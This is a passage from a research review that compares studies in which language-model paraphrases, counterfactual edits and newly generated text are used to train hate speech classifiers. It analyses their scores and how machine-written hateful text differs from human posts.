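| MDA originals | 2,161 | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| MDA paraphrases | 1,444 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| MDA informal rewrites | 1,557 | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |
| MHS originals | 3,013 | 0.540 | 0.791 | 0.338 |
| MHS paraphrases | 2,435 | 0.629 | 0.787 | 0.351 |
| MHS informal rewrites | 2,587 | 0.606 | 0.793 | 0.359 |

Classifiers trained on the rewrites matched those trained on the original posts when tested on the same dataset, even though up to a third of the texts had been lost. Classifiers trained on rewritten MHS posts scored 7 to 9 points higher on MDA than those trained on the originals, and classifiers trained on rewritten MDA posts scored about 2 points higher on MHS. On HateCheck, classifiers trained on rewritten MDA posts did worse than those trained on the originals, and every classifier trained on MHS posts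 scored below 0.41, which is what a program that flags every sentence scores.

The MDA gain survived filtering here, although filtering removed most of it in the larger experiment. One likely reason is that the filter had nine or more rewrites of each post to choose from. If one rewrite lost the post's hostility, another might have kept it, so more hateful posts would have stayed in the training set. In the larger experiment, each model wrote only one paraphrase, and a hateful post dropped out if that paraphrase failed the filter. This explanation is only a guess, because the training sets also differed in size by a factor of ten. Still, generating several rewrites takes little extra work and seems better than discarding most of the hateful class.

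To test whether rewriting protects privacy, Casula gave an annotator 200 rewritten MDA tweets. About half of the originals were still online. The annotator found 60% of those by typing the original text into a search engine, but none by starting from the rewrites. With only about 100 findable posts, the true share traceable from rewrites could still be around 3%, and one person with a search engine is a weak adversary. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) uses a harder test, in which a classifier predicts which of ten people wrote a rewritten review, or whether a man or a woman wrote a rewritten tweet. A rewrite that no search engine can trace may still fail that test if it keeps the author's writing habits. Casula also warns that a language model can leak personal data from its training into the text it writes.

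Rewriting looks useful for sharing data, but it is unproven. Judging by the scores, a classifier can learn about as much from the rewrites as from the originals. The scores don't measure whether the rewrites faithfully record what people posted, so a researcher studying the hate itself would need the originals.

### Edits that flip the label

Paraphrases are meant to keep a post's label, but other researchers ask for the smallest edit that turns a hateful post into a harmless one, or the reverse. The original and edited posts share a topic and most of their words, so a classifier can tell them apart only by the edit that changed the meaning. Researchers call the results counterfactually augmented data.

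Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared edits by people with edits by Polyjuice (a fine-tuned GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They started from DynaHate, whose annotators had already written edits that flipped the label of a text. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on sets of equal size, each half original texts and half edits, and tested them on four other hate speech datasets and HateCheck. They ran a similar experiment on sexism with a smaller dataset, using only edits that made sexist texts non-sexist.

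Hate speech classifiers trained with human edits did best across datasets. Among the single sources, ChatGPT's edits came second and also beat training on the originals alone, while edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. As with paraphrases, human edits lowered scores on the dataset's own test texts and raised them on almost all other datasets.

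The main problem with the machine edits was that many didn't flip the label. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per model for each task without seeing the originals. The table shows the share that still deserved the original label. The figures for the other two models are an average calculated from the published totals.

| Task | ChatGPT | Polyjuice and Flan-T5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
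| Hate speech | 42% | about 84% | 70% |
| Sexism | 14% | about 79% | 57% |

A failed flip does more harm than a failed paraphrase because it puts two nearly identical texts with the same meaning into the training set under opposite labels. Sen and colleagues deliberately left these errors in to measure what a fully automatic method would achieve, so a team that checked its edits should get better results.

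The size of the edits helps explain the failures. In the hate speech data, Polyjuice changed fewer than 2 words or word pieces per text on average and Flan-T5 fewer than 3, which is often too little to change the meaning. People changed about 7 and ChatGPT about 15. The sexism edits only removed sexism, while half of the hate speech task was to make harmless texts hateful, which ChatGPT sometimes refused to do. This difference plausibly explains why ChatGPT's failure rate was three times higher for hate speech than for sexism. Sen and colleagues tried to screen out the refusals, but some entered the training data labelled as hate speech.

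When ChatGPT did write hateful edits, they tended to be crude. The five that were easiest for the classifier to learn all contained the same insulting adjective, and one attacked a virus, not a group of people. Sen and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's edits were too easy for a classifier to learn much from them about borderline cases. The adjective is also a generation artifact, because it reliably marks ChatGPT's hateful text but not everyone who posts hate speech uses it.

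Unlike the paraphrase experiments, this experiment includes a human version of the same task. No humans paraphrased the MHS posts, so it isn't clear how much of the cross-dataset gain in those experiments comes from paraphrasing itself and how much from the models' tendencies, including softening the posts.

### Newer generators

All the results so far come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Later work addresses some of the same questions, usually with a different goal.

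*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used Llama 3 70B to rewrite about 51,000 openly harmful posts as implicit hate, which took 136 hours on one graphics processor. Llama 3 8B couldn't do the task and often just repeated its instructions. The researchers tried both adding the rewrites alongside the original posts and replacing the originals with them. They report significant improvements from rewriting only the posts with the most influence on the classifier, a small part of the dataset. This suggests that a team may not need to rewrite every post. The labels are a risk, though, because readers can disagree about whether a rewrite with no open abuse is harmful.

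Training data made by rewriting neutral text as toxic text has worked less well. Pletenev and colleagues trained models to make toxic text polite, using neutral sentences that Llama 3 and Qwen had rewritten as toxic. These models performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written toxic text. The researchers attribute this to the generators' small, repetitive stock of insults.

Turning hateful posts into harmless ones is easier for a model that already tends to soften what it rewrites. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) studies this tendency in models asked only to paraphrase. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini to build a dataset that pairs hateful posts with harmless versions, and has the model check whether each rewrite keeps the content and removes the toxicity. A classifier could train on these pairs, since each edit changes the label from hateful to harmless, but the dataset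 is meant for training rewriting models. Some posts also have no harmless version because their entire message is hateful.

Later methods also flip labels more reliably. *iFlip* (2026) has a model revise its edit repeatedly in response to feedback, and it beat the earlier methods it was compared with on several general text tasks. Its edits were also larger, which partly defeats the purpose of making minimal changes. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that adding counterfactual versions of posts to the training data, some written by language models, slightly improved F1, precision and recall. The researchers caution that part of the improvement may come from having more training data, and that unrealistic edits may have added noise.

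None of these studies repeats the test that made paraphrasing look promising, which trained the same classifier on originals and on paraphrases, then tested it on datasets built by other people. A current model might better follow the instruction to keep a post's tone, which would mean fewer wrong labels. But if the cross-dataset gain came from softened posts still labeled hateful, better paraphrases could reduce it.

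## Experiments that add generated text to human data

A team that already has some labelled posts can add machine-generated text to them, as Casula and colleagues did when they trained RoBERTa on original posts and paraphrases together. The experiments below mostly add newly generated text rather than paraphrases.

An improvement over training on human posts alone doesn't show that a generator was worth using. In many datasets only one post in ten is hateful, so adding thousands of generated hateful texts also raises the share of hateful examples. A team could do the same by repeating the hateful posts it already has, which is called oversampling. Scores also vary by a point or two between training runs, so a small improvement may be due to chance.

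### GPT-2 and 240,000 extra texts

The best-known success is a 2021 study by Wullach, Adler and Minkov, who used five datasets: Davidson, Founta, Waseem, HatEval and a set of sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For each dataset, they set aside 20% of the posts for testing and fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on the rest, one on the hateful posts and one on the harmless ones. Each copy then generated short texts, without a prompt, that imitated the topics and style of its training posts.

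The researchers used a BERT classifier trained on the human posts to filter the texts generated by the hateful copy. They kept only the texts it classified as hateful with a confidence of at least 0.7, which was about a third of them. They then added equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts to the human posts. In the largest training sets, with 240,000 added texts, people had written only 2% to 15% of the examples.

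The table shows F1 for the hateful class, averaged over the five same-source tests. For comparison, the second column shows F1 when the added text was human posts from the other four datasets.

| Classifier | Human posts only | + up to 80,000 posts from other datasets | + 10,000 generated | + 80,000 generated | + 240,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.9 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 79.4 |
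| RoBERTa | 68.9 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| ALBERT | 80.3 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 |

Adding the first 10,000 generated texts raised BERT's score by 5 points, and adding the next 230,000 raised it by only about 1 more. On average, 10,000 generated texts helped more than a much larger set of human posts from other sources. This comparison gives the generated text an advantage, because GPT-2 had been trained to imitate the dataset used for the test.

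Almost all of the improvement came from recall. Averaged over the three classifiers, adding 240,000 texts raised recall from 70 to 79, while precision stayed at about 82. Wullach and colleagues credit a wider vocabulary, since the generated texts contained many hateful words that the human posts lacked. They don't expect the method to help much with sarcasm or implicit hate. Class balance is another possible cause, because a classifier trained on a balanced set flags more posts. In the Stormfront training set, the hateful share rose from 11% to about 49%. The researchers didn't run an oversampling test, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

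The gains for BERT and RoBERTa are much larger than the variation between runs, which Wullach and colleagues measured for BERT at 0.7 to 1.5 points. ALBERT's gains on Founta, Stormfront and Waseem were 0.7 to 1.8 points, about the same size as that variation.

### The cost in precision on unfamiliar datasets

Wullach and colleagues also trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. *Generative AI for Hate Speech Detection* (Pendzel, Wullach and colleagues, 2023) repeated this test with five models that already had some training on hate speech, including HateBERT and the version of it that Hartvigsen and colleagues had fine-tuned on ToxiGen. Both teams added 240,000 GPT-2 texts. The table gives plain averages of the published scores.

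| Experiment | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models, same-source | 81 → 82 | 70 → 79 | 74 → 80 |
| Three general models, unfamiliar dataset | 72 → 70 | 55 → 71 | 60 → 68 |
| Five hate speech models, unfamiliar dataset | 65 → 58 | 60 → 70 | 61 → 63 |

The middle row leaves out the Davidson dataset because its published scores before augmentation are identical to its same-source scores, which is probably a copying error.

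Some of the F1 gains in the middle row are less useful than they look. ALBERT's F1 on HatEval rose from 29 to 62, the largest gain in the experiment. Its recall rose from 18 to 93 but its precision fell from 76 to 47, which means it flagged about 80% of the tweets. Since 40% of HatEval is hateful, a program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 57.

Pendzel and colleagues' results depend heavily on the test dataset. The next table averages their five models.

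| Test dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 52 → 44 | 41 → 49 | 45 → 46 |
| Stormfront | 55 → 43 | 62 → 74 | 58 → 54 |
| Davidson | 74 → 67 | 72 → 68 | 71 → 67 |
| HatEval | 63 → 54 | 51 → 71 | 55 → 61 |
| Waseem | 79 → 83 | 71 → 87 | 73 → 85 |

The overall gain comes entirely from the Waseem dataset, since F1 on the other four datasets averages 57 both before and after augmentation. The gain also depends on one model, the ToxiGen-trained HateBERT, which had the lowest scores to begin with and improved by 28%. The other four models changed by between −6% and +5%.

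Pendzel and colleagues argue that recall matters more than precision because missed hate speech does serious harm. How good it is to trade precision for recall depends on how common hate speech is. Out of 1,000 Stormfront sentences, about 110 are hateful. Based on the published scores, RoBERTa-Toxicity, one of the models, would catch 82 of them after augmentation instead of 69, but would wrongly flag 93 harmless sentences instead of 47. As with the paraphrases, lowering the classifier's cut-off might have had the same effect, but neither study reports that comparison.

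The test datasets may also have been partly familiar to the classifiers. Pendzel and colleagues drew their 240,000 texts from a pool that GPT-2 generated to imitate all five datasets, and they don't say clearly whether they left out the texts modelled on the test dataset.

Pendzel and colleagues then replaced the GPT-2 texts with 240,000 statements from ToxiGen. RoBERTa-Toxicity's recall rose by 21%, but its precision fell by 30% and its F1 by 14%. On Stormfront, F1 fell from 61 to 30 because the model now flagged more than half of the sentences. They suggest that the results were worse because ToxiGen is further from the test posts in style and content. ToxiGen also wrongly labels many statements as toxic, which probably contributed.

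A prompted GPT-3.5 model, which had no training on these datasets, beat all five augmented models on F1 on every dataset except Waseem.

### Copying the same 500 tweets

Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, ran the missing oversampling test, though on a much smaller scale than the experiments of Wullach and colleagues. They started with 500 or 2,000 human posts, half offensive and half harmless, and added either 2,000 texts from a fine-tuned GPT-2 or, for comparison, 2,000 repeats of the human posts. They trained each classifier on one of four datasets and tested it on all four.

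The table shows F1 scores for the classifiers that started from 500 posts. The generated texts come from the method closest to that of Wullach and colleagues, which uses a separate generator for each label. MDA is the tweet dataset from the paraphrasing experiments, and SOLID is a test set labelled under the same rules as OLID.

| Human posts | Added | MDA | Founta | Social Bias Frames | SOLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
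| 500 from MDA | Nothing | 65.5 | 80.5 | 54.3 | 80.7 |
| 500 from MDA | 2,000 copies | 72.5 | 88.2 | 55.4 | 87.5 |
| 500 from MDA | 2,000 generated | 71.6 | 87.2 | 57.2 | 87.4 |
| 500 from Founta | Nothing | 68.3 | 90.4 | 54.0 | 88.8 |
| 500 from Founta | 2,000 copies | 63.7 | 90.0 | 58.9 | 89.6 |
| 500 from Founta | 2,000 generated | 68.3 | 91.0 | 57.9 | 89.3 |

Generated text improved the MDA classifier by 6 to 7 points on three of the four tests, but copies of the same tweets did as well or slightly better. Longer training probably explains the gains. Class balance can't, because the classes were already balanced. Casula and Tonelli set aside 100 of the 500 posts for validation and trained on the other 400. With three passes through those posts in batches of 32, the classifier's weights were updated only about 39 times, compared with about 225 times when 2,000 texts of any kind were added.

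In one case, copying Founta tweets lowered the score on MDA by almost 5 points, while adding generated text left it unchanged. Overall, Casula and Tonelli conclude that the benefit of generated text is unreliable, and that adding it can unpredictably change which words a classifier associates with offensiveness.

### Groups with few examples

Extra text might help most with target groups that a dataset barely covers. Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, reported that augmentation improved F1 by more than 10% for hate speech about origin, religion and disability.

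Simpler methods can have the same effect. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli added about 30,000 texts from Llama 3.1 8B, OPT or T5 to 1,000 MHS posts. They compared this with adding copies of the posts and with random word edits, the control that Casula also used for paraphrasing. They trained DeBERTa five times for each method. The table shows F1 for the hateful class, overall and for four target groups. The Llama column shows the version with the best overall macro-F1, whose prompt contained example posts and named a target group.

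| Target | Nothing added | Copies | Word edits | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 65.2 | 65.3 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| Origin | 49.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| Religion | 48.5 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| Disability | 69.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 77.4 |
| Age | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.9 | 62.0 |

Adding Llama's texts raised F1 by 8 to 10 points for hate about origin, religion and disability, and random word edits raised it slightly more for all three. Llama did better than word edits only for age, by 3 points, but its scores for age had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. Overall, the gains from both methods are larger than the spread of 1 to 3 points, but the difference between the methods is no larger than that. All the test posts came from MHS, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method helps on another dataset.

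### GPT-3 with a strict filter

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, tried to repeat the success of Wullach and colleagues with a larger generator, GPT-3 Curie. They used six datasets: Davidson, Founta, HatEval, Stormfront, GermEval (German comments) and PCL (patronising and condescending language). They fine-tuned two copies of Curie per dataset and generated about 40,000 texts per class, for a total cost of $269.80.

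The filter discarded most of the toxic output. For the Davidson dataset, only 1,521 of 42,540 supposedly toxic texts survived, compared with 41,790 of 43,479 harmless ones. Adding all the surviving texts therefore made toxic examples a smaller share of the training data. Wullach and colleagues had always added equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts.

This difference in balance explains part of the disappointing result. HateBERT's macro-F1 on Davidson fell from 92.6 to 84.2 when it trained on all the data, but only from 87.8 to 87.7 when the researchers balanced the classes before and after adding text. Even with balancing, adding generated text didn't clearly improve results on any of the four English hate speech datasets. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suspect that Curie's safety training limited how much new hateful text it could write.

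Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz also suggest that their classifiers started out stronger than those of Wullach and colleagues, which would leave less room for improvement. But they compared their macro-F1 with Wullach and colleagues' F1 for the hateful class alone, which is usually lower. Converted to macro-F1, Wullach and colleagues' BERT scores are about 83 on Founta and 89 on Davidson, similar to Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's 82 and 91.

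The only improvement was on PCL. HateBERT scored 73.7 when generated texts were added only to the rare class, compared with 71.8 for the best classifier trained on the original posts. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz had not yet tested this 2-point gain for significance. In a separate five-fold test on PCL, BERT's macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 9 points.

They also trained classifiers on the generated text alone. The scores vary so much there that a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two classifiers perform equally well. For example, HateBERT's drop from 70.5 to 50.7 on Stormfront, when generated text replaced the human posts, was not statistically significant. The researchers also report that the data for fine-tuning Curie on HatEval mistakenly included Spanish tweets, and that 75 of GermEval's 609 test comments also appeared in the training set.

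### Hindi and Vietnamese

Teams working in languages with few labelled posts have the most to gain from generated text. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, imitated this situation in Hindi and Vietnamese. They trained a multilingual BERT on 450 harmless and 100 hateful posts, then added 50 to 350 hateful texts made in one of three ways:

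- machine translations of English hate speech
- translations in which they replaced the American targets with local ones
- new texts from BLOOM, an open multilingual language model, with 3 billion parameters.

They also added the same number of real hateful posts, which few other teams did.

In Hindi, macro-F1 started at 84.5. Adding real posts raised it to as much as 88.5, while adding the three kinds of synthetic text gave scores between 84.1 and 86.0. In Vietnamese, it started at 64.3. Adding real posts raised it to 67.4 at best, while adding synthetic text gave scores between 61.1 and 64.5. The small Hindi gains from synthetic text may be chance, because the scores are averages of three runs with no published spread and move up and down by a point or more as the amount of text grows.

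On a second Hindi dataset, which mixes Hindi and English, the starting score was only 50.8. Adding translated texts lowered it to between 41 and 46, whether or not the researchers had swapped the targets. With BLOOM's texts, it was 51 to 52. Adding more real posts from the first dataset also lowered the score. Khullar and colleagues reason that any extra training text pulls the classifier further towards the first dataset.

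### Newer generators

Later work replaces GPT-2 with current models, but the comparisons are not always better. In *ToxiLab*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on private data covering several kinds of harm, then used the models' output to train a small neural network. The network's F1 on hate speech was 0.61 with text from Mistral 7B without fine-tuning and 0.63 with text from GPT-4. Fine-tuning Mistral on hate speech alone gave 0.59 at best, while fine-tuning it on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text gave 0.67.

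So mixing kinds of harm seems to help the generator, perhaps because it is trained on more varied writing. But the published tables don't include a score for the classifier trained on human data alone, so we can't tell from them whether any of the generated text helped. The advantage of mixing also varies with the amount of fine-tuning. After one pass through the mixed data, F1 on hate speech was 0.59, lower than with the Mistral model that had no fine-tuning. In a further test, F1 on hate speech was between 0.17 and 0.24 for all versions. Judging by the published scores, roughly one text in nine in that test was hateful.

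*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. It halves the training data of four datasets (Waseem, HateXplain, a set of Reddit posts and a set of Discord messages) and replaces the missing half with toxic text from a range of methods. One version puts back the real toxic posts, to show how much the best possible text could achieve. In the paper's own method, small neural networks generate the toxic text, one for each type of toxicity, while another network is trained to distinguish their output from real posts. A language model supplies only harmless sentences, and the training pushes the toxic text away from these. The table shows average F1 on the toxic classes in same-source tests.

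| Added to half of the human data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Word edits | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| Translation into German and back | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B, shown examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Real toxic posts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

Adding real posts raised scores by only 2.4 points, so no method had much room to improve them. ToxiGAN raised them about as much, by 2 to 2.7 points. Adding text from GPT-4.1 nano made both classifiers worse. Li, Fillies and Paschke think safety training makes the commercial models' toxic text too mild. Each score is an average of five runs, but the published table has no standard deviations, so a one-point lead over translation or Mistral may be due to chance. ToxiGAN's advantage over copying was largest when only a quarter of the human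 data remained, but the researchers tested this only on the Discord messages.

### Real posts with machine labels

Dang and colleagues had language models label text that people had written online. The text has no generation artifacts, so any benefit must come from the labels or from the extra human writing.

In their largest experiment, the researchers had four models label about 240,000 texts. They combined the labels using a small program trained on human-labelled posts to decide how much weight to give each model. They then fine-tuned two language models on the resulting data together with seven human-labelled datasets. Macro-F1 on sixteen test sets rose from 54.8 to 65.4 for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 76.1 to 76.7 for Qwen2.5-14B. On the nine test sets from datasets not in the human training data, Llama gained 12 points and Qwen gained 0.4.

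The small model improved a lot by learning from larger teacher models, but its starting score was low. BERT scored about 72 on the same test sets after training on the same seven datasets without machine labels.

Adding 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen raised BERT's average score from 71.6 to 75.2, but almost all of the gain came from Davidson. On the other six English test sets, the average fell from 70.0 to 69.6. Qwen had marked 65% of the added English texts as hateful or offensive, so they probably taught BERT to flag offensive language, which this version of Davidson counts as hateful. Most of the added German texts were harmless, which may explain why the German scores fell. Dang and colleagues do not report the spread between runs.

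### Which conditions go with gains

The table compares the experiments that also report a score without the generated text. Some changes are in F1 points and others in macro-F1 points, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Human texts | Added per human text | Language | Test | Change | Do copies or word edits match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wullach and colleagues | 4,800 to 42,000 | 6 to 50 | English | Same-source | +2 to +9 | Not tested |
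| Wullach and colleagues | Four datasets | About 3 to 8 | English | Cross-dataset | +8 | Not tested |
| Pendzel and colleagues | Four datasets | About 3 to 8 | English | Cross-dataset | +2 | Not tested |
| Casula and Tonelli, 2023 | 500 | 4 | English | Both | 0 to +7 | Mostly yes |
| Casula and Tonelli, 2025 | 1,000 | 30 | English | Same-source | 0 to +3 | Yes |
| Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz | Whole datasets | Varies | English, German | Same-source | Mostly losses, +2 on PCL | Not tested |
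| Khullar and colleagues | 550 | Under 1 | Hindi | Same-source | 0 to +2 | Not tested |
| Khullar and colleagues | 550 | Under 1 | Hindi | Cross-dataset | −9 to +1 | Not tested |
| Khullar and colleagues | 550 | Under 1 | Vietnamese | Same-source | −3 to 0 | Not tested |
| Li, Fillies and Paschke | Half of each dataset | About 1 | English | Same-source | +2 to +3 | Partly |
| Dang and colleagues, BERT | Seven datasets | Under 1 | Four languages | Both | +4 | Not tested |

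A low starting score predicts a gain better than the number of added texts does. ALBERT on HatEval, the ToxiGen-trained HateBERT and Llama 3.2 1B improved the most, and all three did badly without generated text. Classifier size by itself matters less. ALBERT, the smallest model Wullach and colleagues tested at 17 million parameters, gained the least in their same-source tests because it already had the best score.

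Gains also tend to appear when there are few human examples, but in the 2023 experiment most of these gains came from longer training, which copies of the human examples can also provide. Rare target groups benefit as well, though so far random word edits have helped them about as much as text from Llama 3.1. The clearest sign that new text can beat copies is ToxiGAN's lead of about 2 points, but only on test data from the same source as the training data.

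Detectors that have already learned from large amounts of human hate speech gain little from generated text, as when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on PersonaHate. In Pendzel and colleagues' tests, average F1 fell for both HateBERT and ToxDect. Adding text that differs a lot from the posts to be classified can make a detector considerably worse, as ToxiGen did on Stormfront and translated hate speech did on the second Hindi dataset.

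A high ratio of generated to human text isn't harmful in itself. Wullach and colleagues added up to 50 generated texts per human post without losing precision on the same dataset. They had tuned their generators on that dataset and filtered the hateful texts with a classifier trained on it, so the added text resembled the test posts. That resemblance is lost on an unfamiliar dataset, and precision fell on four of the five that Pendzel and colleagues tested.

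## How generated hate speech differs from human hate speech

Classifier scores show that generated text works differently from human text as training data, but not why. A few teams have compared the texts themselves, by having people read them or by counting words. They found that language models tone down hateful posts when they paraphrase them, leave out the groups those posts attack, and overuse certain words. A classifier could learn any of these patterns as a shortcut, but there is little direct evidence so far that classifiers do.

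### Spotting a paraphrase

Casula and colleagues did the closest reading. They had two annotators read 3,500 texts from the experiment in which Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B paraphrased MHS posts. Both annotators had experience with online hate speech and machine-written text.

The annotators first guessed whether a person or a model had written each of 500 texts, made up of 125 human posts and 125 paraphrases from each of three models. They were right 88% of the time, while answering "model" every time would have been right 75% of the time. They recognised 87% of Llama's paraphrases, 90% of Mistral's and 92% of Mixtral's, which implies that they recognised about 83% of the human posts.

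The paraphrases were often recognizable by their convoluted sentences and strangely polite words. One turned a crude demand into a stiff, formal request that expressed the same prejudice. Errors rarely identified them. Among another 3,000 paraphrases, 1,000 from each model, only 1% to 2% had bad grammar and 4% to 5% made no sense given ordinary knowledge of the world.

A formal style helps a classifier only if it's more common in one class than in the other. When a model paraphrases every post, hateful and harmless texts both become more formal. A classifier is more likely to learn that machine-like phrasing means hate when a team adds machine-written text only to the hateful class, as Khullar and colleagues did in Hindi and Vietnamese. This association wouldn't help it classify posts by people. Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether their classifier had learned it.

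### Hate that disappears

The annotators then labelled the 3,000 paraphrases, half of them from hateful posts and half from harmless ones, according to the MHS guidelines. For each model, almost half of the paraphrases got a different label from the original post, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. Since only half of the originals were hateful, the models must have removed the hate from roughly half or more of the hateful posts.

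Some of this loss came from failed paraphrases, in which the model refused or described the post instead of rewording it. These made up 14% of Llama 2's texts, 11% of Mistral's and 5% of Mixtral's, and the annotators counted all of them as harmless. Most of the lost hate came from paraphrases that followed the instruction but softened the post. Safeguards can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and Mixtral, which don't have official safeguards, softened posts only slightly less than Llama 2, which does.

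The figure of almost half also includes ordinary disagreement between annotators. The two annotators labelled only the paraphrases, while the labels for the original posts came from the MHS annotators. They could also answer "unclear", an option that Casula and colleagues had removed from the original labels. Some labels would therefore have changed even if the models had copied the posts word for word. If the same two annotators had also labelled the originals, the results would have shown how many.

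A smaller number of texts changed from harmless to hateful when paraphrased. Many were sarcastic posts that mocked a prejudice, and the paraphrase stated the prejudice as if the writer meant it. A classifier trained on these paraphrases with their original labels learns that sincere hateful statements are harmless.

The classifier trained on Mixtral's paraphrases flagged many more posts than the one trained on the originals, possibly because Mixtral softened some posts that kept their hateful label. However, the classifier's scores don't show which features of the text led to the flags.

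### Missing target groups

The annotators also recorded which of seven kinds of identity each paraphrase mentioned: age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion or sexuality. More than a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group in the original post. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality fell sharply, while mentions of religion and disability fell less. Casula and colleagues suggest that safety training may focus on the most common targets of hate, so models avoid mentioning those groups more than others.

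Posts about several identities at once lost identity mentions more often, and more than half became texts that mentioned only one kind of identity or none. For example, a post attacking Black women might become a post about women in general or a complaint that mentions no group.

An insult that doesn't target a group isn't hate speech under most definitions. If it keeps the hateful label, a classifier trained on it learns to treat general rudeness as hate. This could be one reason training on paraphrases helped so much on MDA, which counts offensive tweets regardless of whom they target.

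Casula and colleagues warn that losing groups from the training data could make a classifier less fair to people who already face the most abuse. They base this warning on the texts and don't report classifier scores for each group, so it isn't known whether detection of hate against women, for instance, got worse. Casula's experiments with adding newly generated text do include scores by group, but those scores can't be used to tell, because some of the prompts named the group, which made the texts more realistic. HateCheck could be used to test this directly, since its sentences are sorted by target group.

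### Words that signal hate

Casula and colleagues also calculated which words were most strongly associated with the hateful class. In the human posts, most of these words were slurs and profanities. The lists for the paraphrases had no slurs, and ordinary words took their place. In Mixtral's paraphrases, "individuals" was among the top ten words for all seven kinds of identity, and "woman" and "homosexual" were also on the lists.

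A classifier that learned these associations would wrongly flag harmless posts that mention women or gay people. The word "individuals" would not help it detect human hate speech, because people rarely use that word when they insult someone.

Llama's lists included "language" and "offensive" for all seven kinds of identity, and "respectful" for several. These words probably come from failed paraphrases in which Llama objected to the post instead of rewording it. If all of Llama's failures came from hateful posts, they would make up 28% of its hateful examples in the annotated sample. A classifier trained on these failures could learn to flag people who object to hate speech.

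These findings are about the training data, and Casula and colleagues left the question of whether classifiers use these words as shortcuts to future work.

The instructions given to the model also affect which words signal abuse. In the plain paraphrases from Casula's smaller rewriting experiment, "people" and "individual" were among the words most associated with abuse. In the informal rewrites, "dude" and "hey" replaced them. Asking for a casual tone made the texts sound less like official letters but gave a classifier new words to use as shortcuts. "Trump" and "Covid", which were signals of abuse in the original MDA tweets, remained so in both sets of rewrites.

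The rewrites had more varied wording than the original texts but fewer swear words. Casula measured variety by how long a text typically runs before its words become repetitive, with a higher score meaning more variety. The original MHS posts scored 52, the paraphrases 65 and the informal rewrites 66. The MDA scores, in the same order, were 52, 60 and 70. This measure doesn't detect whether a model repeats the same few expressions across thousands of texts.

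### Do models know too few insults?

Pletenev and colleagues counted the insults in whole datasets of human-written and machine-written toxic sentences. To create the machine-written sets, they used five models modified not to refuse, which made neutral sentences from ParaDetox and negative film reviews from SST-2 toxic. ParaDetox is a human-made dataset that pairs toxic sentences with polite versions. The human-written toxic sentences contained 390 distinct insults, and the ten machine-written sets each contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

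The researchers then trained BART, a model that rewrites text, to turn toxic sentences into polite ones, and tested it on human-written toxic sentences. The combined score in the table reflects whether the output is non-toxic, keeps the meaning and reads fluently. The table also gives separate scores for non-toxicity and meaning, and orders the datasets by how many insults they contain.

| Training data | Distinct insults | Free of toxicity | Meaning kept | Combined |
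|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences by people | 390 | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| ParaDetox, Qwen3 32B | 367 | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.455 |
| ParaDetox, Llama 3 8B | 342 | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.434 |
| ParaDetox, Qwen3 8B | 320 | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.428 |
| ParaDetox, Cogito 8B | 310 | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.459 |
| ParaDetox, Llama 3 72B | 293 | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.451 |
| SST-2, Qwen3 32B | 386 | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.338 |
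| SST-2, Cogito 8B | 371 | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.334 |
| SST-2, Qwen3 8B | 363 | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.349 |
| SST-2, Llama 3 8B | 353 | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.322 |
| SST-2, Llama 3 72B | 326 | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.362 |

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the narrow range of insults, but their own results don't fit this well. The SST-2 set from Qwen3 32B has only four fewer insults than the human data, yet the model trained on it scored 0.338. The SST-2 sets contain more insults on average than the ParaDetox sets (360 versus 326), but the models trained on them all scored lower. Within each source, more insults didn't lead to higher scores either, and the best SST-2 score came from the set with the fewest.

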